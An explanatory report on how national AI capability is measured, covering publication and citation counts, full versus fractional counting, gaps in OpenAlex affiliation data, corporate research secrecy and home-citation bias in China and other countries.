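# Measuring National Frontier AI Capability: Publications, Citations and Their Alternatives

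## National AI capability and how it is measured

China leads the world in the number of AI research papers it publishes and in the citations those papers receive. The United States makes more of the leading AI models, the trained systems behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports both findings. People often use papers and citations to judge which country is ahead in AI, but counting leading models gives a different answer.

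The phrase "national AI capability" has at least three meanings. It can mean what the best model from a country's developers can do today. Frontier AI capability is what the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given date can do, and a country can reach that frontier with a single strong laboratory. The phrase can also mean the skilled researchers, advanced chips, electricity, money and practical know-how needed to build the next model. Finally, it can mean the breadth of a country's research base, which is how many people and institutions can do AI research and in how many subfields.

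A country can be strong on one measure of AI capability and weak on another. A country with one excellent company and few universities would do well on its best model and badly on breadth. One with hundreds of busy university departments, but no company able to pay for a large training run, would do well on breadth and badly on its best model. A third might have a strong model now but no way to buy the chips for its successor. Universities write most AI papers, by Stanford HAI's count, while companies release nearly all of the models that experts consider notable.

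People who rank countries by papers usually assume that publication output is linked to technological capability. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) states that publication output is a leading indicator of capability, meaning that it changes before capability does. If that is right, the country with the most papers today will have the best models later, and any current mismatch between papers and models is only a delay. The claim can be tested only if someone specifies how long the delay is, because otherwise any mismatch can be explained by saying that not enough time has passed.

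### What makes a paper, a model or a chip "national"

Stanford HAI assigns papers to countries by the authors' institutions, so a paper by a Chinese citizen working at an American university adds to the American total.

Models are harder to assign to a country, because a company may have its headquarters in one country and laboratories in several. Stanford HAI takes its list of notable models from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI models and chips. It credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing the model works at an institution based there. Epoch AI's database assigns a model to the country of the organisation that developed it, and uses the label "Multinational" for organisations tied to several countries. Suppose a Californian company describes a new model in a paper with twenty authors, one of whom works at a university in Toronto.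 Stanford would credit the model to both the United States and Canada. Epoch AI would count it for Canada only if its database listed the university among the developers.

A chip can be owned in one country, used from a second and located in a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks the owner but not the location. When a laboratory rents computing power from a cloud company, the estimates count the chips as the cloud company's. This affects well-known developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

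Data centres are also often located in one country and owned by a company from another. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate a large share of them by investment value. A state can claim legal authority over both the data centres on its territory and its own companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to answer government requests for data wherever it is stored. A data centre near Madrid with an American operator therefore counts as Spanish computing power by location, but is also subject to American law for some purposes.

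Studies of researchers also consider the country where a person studied. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which follows researchers with papers at a leading AI conference, treats the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as the country of origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, use the same definition and call it a "rough proxy", since an Indian student who takes her first degree in Texas is counted as American. They record country of origin separately from the researcher's graduate school, current employer and the country of the employer's headquarters. The location of headquarters matters because their sample covers people who studied or worked at institutions with US headquarters in 2019, which, as worded, includes a researcher in the Beijing laboratory of an American company.

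Yang Zhilin's career, which appears in their data, illustrates most of these definitions. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote widely cited papers during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. He counts as Chinese throughout if classified by first degree. His doctoral papers count as American by affiliation, and the Kimi models count as Chinese by headquarters.

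### How a paper becomes a data point

A national paper count comes out of a chain of decisions, most of them automatic, and each one can change the total.

Stanford HAI counts AI publications using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of papers, authors and institutions, and includes only those in English. The count therefore excludes papers in Chinese and any work that is never catalogued, such as a company's internal reports.

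A program called the CSO Classifier then identifies the AI papers by comparing each paper's title and abstract with a map of about 15,000 computer science topics. It looks first for exact matches, then for related topics using word embeddings, which are numerical representations that place words of similar meaning close together. Finally, it discards outliers and adds broader headings. It does not assess a paper's importance, so an old image-recognition method applied to photographs of crops can be counted as easily as a new way of training large models. That is reasonable for measuring how widely a country does AI research, but much less so for identifying who works at the frontier.

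OpenAlex takes the countries of each author's institutions from the paper itself or infers them from the author's most recent publications. The inferred country may be out of date if the author has just moved. If neither source gives a country, the paper goes into an "unknown" group, which in the 2024 data is larger than any single country's share.

Citation measures also require a citation window, the period after publication during which citations count. Without a fixed window, comparisons across years favour older papers, which have had more time to collect citations. Waltman and van Eck (2015) use a four-year window in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year and warns that the lists can change as citations accumulate. A longer window gives more stable results but delays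 them. A paper from 2024 will not have a complete four-year record until about 2028, by which time several generations of models will have come out.

### Full and fractional counting

National totals depend on how papers with affiliations in more than one country are credited. Full counting, also called whole counting, gives each country named on a paper one whole credit. A paper with two authors at American universities and one at a Chinese university therefore gives the United States one credit and China one. Stanford HAI counts this way and explains its method with the same example. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records critics' objection that the national totals add up to more than the number of papers in the world.

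Fractional counting divides a single credit for each paper among the countries involved. Suppose two thirds of a paper's authors are in the United States and one third are in China. Country-level fractional counting gives each country half the credit, while author-level fractional counting gives the United States two thirds and China one third. Waltman and van Eck prefer the author-level version, or a similar one based on the addresses printed on the paper, since a country that supplied nine of ten authors probably did more than half of the work. *Statistical relationships between corresponding authorship, international co-authorship and citation impact* (2020) explores giving all the credit to the country of the corresponding author, the person who handles correspondence about the paper. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) reviews the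 many other variants.

An invented set of 100 papers shows the effect on national totals. Thirty have authors only in the United States, and 40 have authors only in China. The other 30 are joint papers like the one above. Each has two authors in the United States and one in China, and the corresponding author is at an American university.

| Counting rule | One joint paper: US | One joint paper: China | All 100 papers: US | All 100 papers: China | Sum of credits |
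|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Fractional, by country | 1/2 | 1/2 | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Fractional, by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Corresponding author only | 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Every row covers the same papers. China leads by ten under full counting and country-level fractional counting. The two countries tie when each author has equal weight, and the United States leads by twenty when only the corresponding author counts.

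Waltman and van Eck compared full counting with fractional counting by address on papers from all sciences published in 2009 and 2010. Switching from full to fractional counting cut the American total by 16%, from 693,107 to 580,142, and the Chinese total by 12%, from 265,850 to 232,774. The American total fell only from 2.6 to 2.5 times the Chinese one. Switzerland, whose researchers write much of their work with foreign colleagues, lost 42%, while Turkey lost 9%. The choice of method matters most for small countries with many foreign partners. It has also become more important over time, since papers with authors in several countries rose from 4.6% of all publications in 1981 to 21.5% in 2010.

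The counting method also affects citation averages. International papers tend to receive more citations than others, and full counting includes each of them once for every country involved. Waltman and van Eck ranked 25 countries by average citations per paper, adjusted for differences between fields. The United States came eighth under full counting and fourth under fractional counting, because several European countries lost more from the change than it did. The inflation from full counting is smaller in mathematics and computer science (6.9%) than across all fields (12.6%), so AI rankings may be less affected than medical ones.

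It seems best to treat the two methods as measures of different things. Full counting shows how many papers a country took part in, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work it did.

### Validity and reliability

An indicator is a number that stands for something nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of researchers using income to represent socioeconomic status, which assumes some relation between the two. National AI capability cannot be observed directly either, and a paper count is an indicator of it in roughly the way that income is an indicator of status.

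Reliability is the degree to which an indicator gives the same result each time. Paper counts are reliable because the same classifier run on the same copy of the database returns the same total. Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what it is meant to measure, and repeating a count does not establish that.

Jacobs and Wallach show why with a person's height. They write each reading as the true height plus an error,

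$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n.$$

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, as they might with a decent ruler, the average of many readings converges on the true height. But on dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, men more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would therefore give a precise but wrong answer, and the error would differ between the groups being compared.

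National AI data can have the same lopsided errors. Stanford HAI also counts AI projects on GitHub, the American code-sharing site, and cautions that the figures probably undercount China's projects, since many Chinese developers use domestic sites such as Gitee. Collecting more GitHub data would not fix that problem.

An indicator's validity also depends on what it is used to measure. A paper count may be a good indicator of the breadth of a country's research base but a poor indicator of its frontier capability. Some disagreements about which country is ahead therefore have little to do with data. If one analyst means the best model and another means the research base, they can accept the same figures and still reach opposite conclusions. Jacobs and Wallach find the same confusion in debates about fairness in computing, where people argue over formulas when they actually disagree about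 what fairness is.

There is no true value of national AI capability to check an indicator against, so researchers can only test whether it agrees with independent indicators of the same thing and whether it predicts what it should. When two indicators disagree, as those based on papers and those based on models do for China and the United States, either at least one is wrong or they measure different things.

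### Inputs, research output and finished systems

Indicators also differ in the stage of AI development they measure. Input measures count resources such as researchers, chips, data centres and money. Measures of research output count papers, citations and patents. Measures of finished systems cover the models and their test results.

Inputs mainly indicate a country's means to build the next model, not how well they are used. Epoch AI points out that Google's computing power serves its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, but also its other products and cloud customers. A national chip total is therefore more useful as a rough ceiling on what could go into future models than as an estimate of what will. Research output mainly indicates the breadth of the research base. Using it to measure frontier capability requires the further assumption that published research leads to strong models in the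 country that published it, even though other countries can read the same papers.

Finished systems are the closest measure of the best model a country has now, but a list of models mixes several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it meets at least one of five criteria: it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance, has many citations, cost a great deal to train, or has many users. A count of notable models therefore partly measures citations and training cost, which is an input, even though the items counted are finished systems.

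Benchmarks test what models can do, but developers choose which results to report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) compares Indian models with the global frontier. That comparison is difficult because organisations test their models on different questions, with different software, and publish different parts of the results. An assessment that ignores these differences can mistake missing results for weak capability. A country whose developers publish no score on a test may have a weak model, or a good one that nobody ran on that test.

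## Counts of AI papers and what they leave out

Researchers published about 258,000 English-language AI papers in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 17.8% of the 2024 papers to China, 11.1% to Europe, 7.6% to India, 7.3% to the United States and 17.1% to the rest of the world. OpenAlex, the catalogue behind the count, lists no country for the other 39.3%.

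The six shares add up to exactly 100%, but under full counting, shares of papers would add up to more. Stanford HAI probably divided by the total number of credits instead of the number of papers, counting one credit for each paper of unknown origin. This choice doesn't affect a comparison between two countries.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts AI papers only among those that OpenAlex files under computer science, and its editors say they may therefore miss AI research in other fields. A paper on finding tumours in scans could go uncounted because OpenAlex files it under medicine. According to Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, AI-related papers in the natural, physical and life sciences grew by 26% to 28% in a year. The computer science total grew by about 6%. The omission matters little for judging who builds the best general-purpose models,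 but it leaves a gap in any measure of how widely a country uses AI in research.

### Papers with no known country

Roughly 100,000 AI papers from 2024 have no recorded country, and the national shares depend on what one assumes about them. The simplest approach is to leave them out, which gives China 29% of the remaining papers and the United States 12%. This amounts to assuming that the unknown papers have the same national mix as the known ones.

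China's true share could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the papers of unknown origin are Chinese, to 57%, if all of them are. The American share could likewise be anywhere from 7% to 47%. These ranges overlap, so the figures alone do not prove that China is ahead.

In practice, the overlap raises little doubt that China wrote more papers than the United States. If China wrote the same share of the unknown papers as of the known ones, the United States would need to have written about 56% of the unknown papers to draw level, compared with 12% of the known ones. The order of India and the United States is much less certain, because only a quarter of a percentage point separates them.

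The right assumption about papers with no country also depends on why the country is missing. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million journal articles from 25 publishers. In a September 2025 copy of the database, 95% of the articles from 2023 had an institution attached, but only 61% of the most recent ones did, though the authors' names were still there. Coverage dropped further when OpenAlex moved to a new version, called Walden, in November 2025. Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample, had the lowest coverage, with institutions for only 6.3% of its 2025 articles in Walden.

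Jahn thinks the likely reason is that Elsevier and Springer Nature do not send affiliations to Crossref, a registry of publication records that OpenAlex draws on, whereas Wiley does. Technical faults in OpenAlex probably contributed too. If that is right, a paper's chance of having no country recorded depends mainly on who published it, and only indirectly on where its authors work.

The missing countries also explain a confusing number in the press. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* credited China with 23.2% of the world's AI publications and attributed the figure to the new AI Index. The figure comes from the previous edition and refers to papers from 2023. The article's 69.7% for China's share of AI patents is also from the previous edition (the new one has 74.2%), but its citation shares are from the new one.

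A reader who put 23.2% beside 17.8% might conclude that China's share had dropped by more than five points in a year. But the unknown group almost doubled over the same period, and that accounts for the whole change:

| Country or region | 2023, all papers | 2023, known country only | 2024, all papers | 2024, known country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 29.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 19.2% | 11.1% | 18.2% |
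| India | 9.2% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 28.4% | 17.1% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | – | 39.3% | – |

China's share of papers with a known country was 29.2% in both years. The American share seemed to fall from 9.2% to 7.3%, but it rose slightly among papers with a known country.

The table also provides a rough test of the assumption about papers with no known country. If the papers that lost their country information in 2024 had come mostly from China, China's share of the remaining papers should have dropped, but it did not change. A real increase in Chinese output could have hidden such a drop. However, the other shares also moved by a point or less, and it is unlikely that real changes and missing data cancelled out for every country.

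That test covers only the recent losses. According to Stanford HAI's figures, 20.7% of papers already lacked a country in 2023, and those may well differ from the others. They received only 7.5% of the citations, less than a third as many per paper as the rest. Few of them are likely to have come from leading laboratories.

Some evidence suggests that poorer countries are over-represented among papers with no recorded institution. In *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024), 80% of a sample of 30 African papers had no institution assigned. The sample was small and included only papers missing from the rival databases, so it suggests the direction of the bias but little more. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (Zheng, Miao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which missing data hid Chinese institutions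 in particular.

It seems most reasonable to assume that papers whose country is unknown have roughly the same national mix as the rest, perhaps with a somewhat smaller American share. On that assumption, China wrote about 29% of English-language AI papers in 2024 and the United States about 12% or a little less.

OpenAlex has long lacked country data for many works. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026), which covers 187 million works in all fields, finds no country for more than 60% of the works in every year from 2000 to 2005. *Red alert* (2025) finds that in recent years less than 1% of records in Scopus, Elsevier's commercial database, had an affiliation but no country. That figure leaves out records with no affiliation at all, so the difference between the two databases is probably smaller than it looks.

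### Chinese papers in the database

OpenAlex's historical data on China has a separate fault. According to the database, China's English-language output across all sciences caught up with the American total in 2011 and then shrank sharply until 2016. Web of Science and Scopus, the two main commercial databases, show steady growth over the same years.

Zheng and colleagues traced the difference to journals that had disappeared from OpenAlex. Some 4,500 journals disappeared between 2011 and 2016, and they had accounted for about 41% of the 2011 papers. Nearly all of those papers had come from the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), China's largest bibliographic database, which supplied 60% to 70% of OpenAlex's Chinese papers from 2003 to 2011 and almost none by 2016. When the researchers removed the CNKI papers, the rise and fall vanished. They had first suspected that OpenAlex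 had placed foreign institutions in China by mistake. Of the Chinese institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016, they checked the 50 with the most papers, and all 50 were in China.

Those papers did not belong in an English-language count. OpenAlex infers a paper's language from its title and abstract, which Chinese journals often supply in English. When Zheng and colleagues read a sample of CNKI papers labelled as English, 99% were in Chinese.

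This affects how far back one can reliably trace China's rise in AI. Stanford HAI reports that China's share has grown steadily since 2016, the year the artificial dip reached its lowest point. OpenAlex agrees closely with the other two databases from 2016 onwards, so that growth is probably real. Comparing 2024 with 2013, the first year in Stanford HAI's charts, is less reliable because CNKI still supplied about a third of OpenAlex's Chinese papers in 2014. Zheng and colleagues did not look at AI papers separately, so the distortion in those papers could be larger or smaller.

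Today's counts of AI papers include almost no research in Chinese. OpenAlex labels only 5,140 publications from 2000 to 2023 as Chinese-language. So China's research base must be larger than the English count indicates, though the most important frontier papers tend to appear in English.

### Research that companies do not publish

Paper counts miss some published papers and also leave out unpublished work, most of which happens in companies.

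Universities wrote 68.1% of the 2024 AI papers with a known affiliation, and companies wrote 11.5%. For finished models the proportions are reversed. Of the 102 notable models from 2025 on Epoch AI's hand-picked list, 93 came from companies and two from universities, according to Stanford HAI. (The first version of the 2026 edition used an earlier copy of the list and had 87 of 95 from companies.)

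Stanford HAI put industry's share of all AI papers at 7.1% for 2023 and 11.5% for 2024, although people sometimes say the share is shrinking. The increase is hard to trust because the figures for other sectors changed implausibly fast.

Over the same year, the universities' share fell from 84.9% to 68.1%, and the share of Chinese papers from government institutions rose from 7% to 25%. Research systems do not change that quickly, so a more likely cause is the missing affiliations. Universities write most journal articles and therefore lose the most papers from their count when journal publishers stop supplying that data.

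However, industry's share of the most-cited papers has shrunk. Companies working alone wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, 19 for 2022, seven for 2023 and six for 2024. Joint papers by companies and universities rose from 31 in 2021 to 35 in 2022, but they also fell in 2023, to 25, bringing the combined total down from 54 in 2022 to 32 in 2023.

Stanford HAI links the decline to industrial laboratories publishing less often or disclosing less when they publish. That is plausible, but the list always has 100 places, so companies can also lose places when university papers attract more citations. The number of papers on the list from universities working alone rose from 27 in 2022 to 42 in 2023.

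In 2025, developers released 81 of the 102 notable models without their training code and made the training code open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as were released without any. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much large AI companies reveal about their models, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year. Lynch notes that companies often disclose least about their most capable models.

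Paper counts do not reflect secrecy, because a report that reveals very little counts as much as a detailed one. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report was one of the most-cited AI papers of 2023, but it did not disclose the model's size or training method.

Some laboratories have also begun to hold papers back. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times investigation in which seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and most language models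 still use it.

DeepMind apparently had motives besides commercial secrecy for withholding research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times it had also held back work that showed Google's own models doing poorly or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Developers sometimes publish safety documents late, too. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and limits. OpenAI had published the equivalent for Deep Research weeks after launch.

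A six-month embargo only delays a paper, so it has little effect on a yearly count. If American companies permanently withheld 200 papers a year, the American total, which was around 19,000 in 2024, would fall by only about 1%, even if those papers explained how to train the best models in the world.

### Learning from silence

A lack of published papers can be a sign of secret research. In 1940, American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving in the air force in early 1942 when he looked through foreign journals and found no new work on fission. He inferred that the Americans had made the subject secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

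Flyorov could notice the silence because few people worked on fission and nearly all of them had stopped publishing. This would be much harder in AI, where total output is still growing and companies that keep their training methods secret still publish about other things. An analyst would have to follow particular laboratories and topics, and look for researchers who used to write about training large models and no longer do. Even then, the silence would show only that a company had something to protect, not how good it was.

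If only American companies are withholding their best work, paper counts make China look stronger than it is relative to the United States. The evidence on Chinese companies is mixed and covers too few cases to establish a trend. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published detailed reports on its V3 and R1 models, and a version of the R1 paper appeared in the journal Nature in September 2025. In the same month Alibaba released its largest model, Qwen3-Max, without the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), although it had published the weights of many smaller ones. American companies still publish a good deal. According to Stanford HAI, companies wrote about a quarter of American AI papers in 2024 and 18% of Chinese ones, though these figures have the same affiliation problem as the other sector shares.

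### What paper counts are good for

Anyone can count papers for free with OpenAlex, a catalogue run by the nonprofit OurResearch. Anyone can also download all of it and repeat a count. Web of Science and Scopus charge for subscriptions and restrict what users may share.

Paper counts also cover nearly every country. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) finds 168 million works from 2000 to 2022 in OpenAlex, including some from Kosovo and Bhutan, which have no records in Scopus. Lists of models are much less useful for most countries. Stanford HAI's chart of notable models from 2025 includes only eight countries and territories, five of them with one model each. It cannot be used to compare Brazil with Nigeria or to track whether either is improving, whereas a paper count can.

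Counts can also show changes in what researchers work on. By Stanford HAI's classification, papers on generative AI rose from about 13,000 in 2023 to 34,000 in 2024, while the total number of AI papers hardly grew.

The best argument for counting papers is that it takes trained people to write them, so a country's total should follow the size of its research workforce. This is probably true over long periods and for countries where most researchers work in universities, but less so for the United States. Zeki, a data company that identifies leading AI authors and inventors outside China, finds about 220,500 of them in the United States and 50,500 in India, according to Stanford HAI. The United States has more than four times as many as India but publishes slightly fewer papers. Zeki's definition may favour the United States, but part of the gap presumably consists of people who build models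 or file patents in companies and seldom publish. The link between papers and people may weaken further now that researchers can use AI to write papers.

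## Citations from a country's own researchers

Counting papers gives a weak paper the same credit as a strong one, so people who rank countries often count citations instead, assuming that researchers cite work they have found useful. But a country's total includes home citations, which come from its own researchers, and people may cite the work of a colleague, a former supervisor or a likely referee for reasons other than its usefulness. In a country with as many researchers as China, home citations can make up most of the total.

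Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured how much home citations have raised China's position. They took 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals, covering 20 fields of science, engineering and medicine. Each journal ranks in the top tenth of its field on two measures of citation influence. The economists then collected the 202 million citations to those articles from papers in Web of Science, and counted both the citing and cited papers fractionally, by address. If half the addresses on a paper are in China, and it cites a paper with half its addresses in Germany, then Germany receives a quarter of a citation from China.

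By this count, 57.2% of the citations to Chinese articles come from China. The share from the home country is 37.1% for the United States, 26.8% for India and 24.8% for Iran.

### From home share to home bias

A country can have a high home share simply because it publishes many papers, even if its researchers don't favour their compatriots. A country that writes a fifth of the world's papers also writes about a fifth of its reference lists, so its researchers would supply about a fifth of the citations to any body of work, including their own country's, if they paid no attention to nationality. Qiu and colleagues call this benchmark a "dartboard approach", because citations land on countries at rates that depend only on size.

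Home bias is the gap between the actual home share and the benchmark. If $C_{ij}$ is the number of citations from country $j$'s papers to country $i$'s articles, and $P_i$ is the number of papers country $i$ publishes, then

$$\text{home bias}_i = \frac{C_{ii}}{\sum_j C_{ij}} - \frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}.$$

China wrote 14.9% of the world's papers over the period, so its home bias is 57.2 − 14.9 = 42.3 percentage points. The American figure is 37.1 − 21.2 = 15.9 points. India and Iran are closest to China, at 23.2 points each. Every country in the comparison has some home bias.

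China's bias was already 28.5 points for articles published in 2000 and has grown steadily, while other countries' biases have hardly changed. China also has the largest bias in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science. Iran's is larger in space science, and Brazil's is larger in pharmacology.

Qiu and colleagues give two estimates of the gap that seem to conflict. They conclude that China's home bias is almost twice that of other countries, which fits the comparison with India and Iran. Elsewhere they put it at no less than seven times that of the average country. The larger multiple comes from a regression on citations among nearly 190 countries, which gives each country equal weight regardless of size. Most countries publish little, so their researchers have few compatriots to cite, and the average home bias is only two or three points. China's is about 27 to 32 points higher. It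 is 2.7 times that of the United States, the country most often compared with China in rankings.

### Correcting the totals

To correct a country's total, Qiu and colleagues keep all the foreign citations and shrink the home citations to the number that the benchmark predicts. Let $T$ be a country's total citations, $h$ its home share and $p$ its share of the world's papers. The country has $T(1-h)$ foreign citations and $hT$ home citations. Multiplying the home citations by $p/h$ leaves $pT$, so the corrected total is

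$$T(1-h) + \frac{p}{h}\,hT = T\,[1-(h-p)].$$

The term $h-p$ is the home bias, so the whole procedure amounts to multiplying the total by one minus the home bias.

China has 16.9 million citations, about 9.7 million of them domestic and 7.2 million foreign. The correction reduces the domestic citations to 2.5 million and the total to about 9.8 million, moving China from second place to fourth, behind the United Kingdom and Germany, which had 13.8 million and 12.2 million before correction. Japan's uncorrected total is also 9.8 million, so China stays ahead of Japan only because the correction lowers Japan's total too. The American total falls from about 81 million to about 68 million.

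The correction is too small in one respect, because it allows China home citations equal to 14.9% of a total that still includes the excess home citations. If Chinese researchers cited Chinese articles at the same rate as foreign researchers do, the 7.2 million foreign citations would be 85.1% of the total, which would be about 8.5 million.

China does worse on citations per paper. The United States comes first with 71.4, while China comes 14th with 39.7 and falls to 20th, with 23.0, after the correction for home citations. Most of China's drop in this ranking therefore comes from its large citation total being spread over many papers rather than from the correction.

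Both rankings also pool articles from 22 years, during which China's share of the articles in these journals rose from 1.1% to 25.8%. Older articles have had longer to collect citations, so a country that published heavily at the start has an advantage in both totals and averages. The fourth place is best read as a position based on what each country had built up since 2000, and the position in 2021 could be quite different. The difference could be especially large in computer science, where China's share of the articles rose from 2.4% to 42.5%.

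### Subtracting or dividing

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*. Two of the three work at the library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a Chinese government research programme partly funded the study. They built a network of about 45 million Web of Science papers published between 1980 and 2025 and assigned each paper to its first author's country.

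Their benchmark is a randomly rewired citation network in which each paper keeps its number of references and citations, and the references keep their publication years. Rewiring removes any preference for compatriots, so the remaining home citations are those that size and timing would produce by chance. The researchers rewired the network ten times and divided the actual home share by the average home share in the rewired networks.

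China's ratio has stayed above 1, so its papers receive more home citations than chance would predict. But the ratio has been falling and is low compared with those of the United States, India, the United Kingdom and Germany. Deng and colleagues conclude that much of China's apparent home bias comes from its size. They agree with Qiu and colleagues about the raw facts, finding that China's actual home share is above 50% and still rising.

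Much of the disagreement comes from the choice between subtracting the benchmark and dividing by it. *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (Baccini and Petrovich, 2023) reviews the proposed formulas and explains a drawback of ratios. A country that writes a third of the world's papers cannot have a ratio above 3, because its home share cannot exceed 100%, while a country that writes 3.3% of them could reach 30. Some researchers therefore prefer an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a citation to a country's work comes from home with the odds that a randomly chosen paper does.

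All three formulas can be applied to the figures from Qiu and colleagues:

| Country | Home share | Share of world's papers | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 | 20.3 |

China has by far the largest home bias of the four countries if it is calculated by subtraction, but a smaller one than India and Iran if by division. Whether China ranks as the most home-biased therefore depends on the formula. It is more home-biased than the United States on every formula, at least in these data.

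The arithmetic may also explain why one team finds the bias growing and the other finds it shrinking. China's share of the papers in Web of Science rose from about 5% in 2000 to 26% in 2018. If the preference for citing at home, measured by the odds ratio, had stayed at 7.6 throughout, the expected home share would have risen from 30% to 73%. The difference between the home share and China's share of papers would have grown from 25 points to 47, while the ratio between them would have fallen from 5.6 to 2.8. China's growth alone could therefore produce both trends, so neither shows that Chinese researchers have become more or less inclined to cite each other.

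The shuffled benchmark has the clear advantage of accounting for publication dates. Most Chinese articles in the sample are recent, so most of the papers citing them are recent too, and China's share of recent papers was well above its 22-year average of 14.9%. If the right share were 25%, China's home bias would be 32 points and its corrected total about 11.5 million, close to Germany's uncorrected 12.2 million. Qiu and colleagues partly address this in their regression, which compares countries within four periods and still finds a very large bias for China, but their headline ranking uses the 22-year average.

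### Why researchers cite at home

People have good reasons to cite work from their own country, although the word "bias" suggests favouritism. They hear about it at seminars, they can read it in their own language, and if their country specialises in a subject, its researchers will have written much of the relevant literature. Deng and colleagues concede that their method cannot separate these reasons from preference.

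Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence that favouritism contributes to home bias. In countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. If specialisation were the whole explanation, one would expect the reverse. China's bias also barely changed when they controlled for distance and language similarity between countries. But most researchers who read Chinese work in China, so the language control can hardly separate the effect of reading Chinese from the effect of working there.

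They also point out that China's home bias in trade is among the lowest in their comparison, and infer that the cause of the citation bias lies in the Chinese research system. That inference seems weak, since the causes of a country's exports have little to do with whom its scientists cite. The paper does not try to settle the mechanism, but it mentions a study of nanotechnology by Tang, Shapira and Youtie (2015), who found more citing within personal, institutional and national networks in China than elsewhere. They speculated that *guanxi*, the norms of personal relationships, leads researchers to cite colleagues and the senior figures who review their grants and promotions.

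Baccini and Petrovich measured home citations in two ways. They used Scopus data on 50 countries from 1996 to 2019 and counted only citations made in the same year as the cited paper or the year after. Their broad count includes any citation between two papers that share a country, while their narrow count includes only authors' citations of their own earlier papers. By the broad count, the average home shares were similar, at 57.0% for China and 56.1% for the United States. By the narrow count, they were 30.5% for China and 21.7% for the United States.

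The broad American figure is far above the 37.1% that Qiu and colleagues found, probably because of the method. A joint American and Chinese paper counts as home-cited for the United States even when the citing paper is entirely Chinese. A short window also raises home shares, since authors tend to cite their own work before others cite it.

China's trend is unlike that of any other country in the study. Its broad share rose by 24 points between 1996 and 2018, while its narrow share fell by 22. Chinese researchers came to cite their own papers less, so the growth came from citations by others. Baccini and Petrovich read this as a sign of success abroad, arguing that foreign partners increasingly cite the papers they wrote with Chinese colleagues. But only 17.9% of Chinese papers in their data have a foreign co-author, compared with 27.5% of American ones. It seems more likely that most of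 the growth came from Chinese groups citing other Chinese groups. That could be because the research community grew or because groups traded citations, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

China is also missing from their list of 12 countries with anomalous trends, which includes Italy, Russia, Iran and Indonesia. In those 12 countries, the share of citations from their own researchers did not follow the usual decline as output grew, and each government had adopted policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations.

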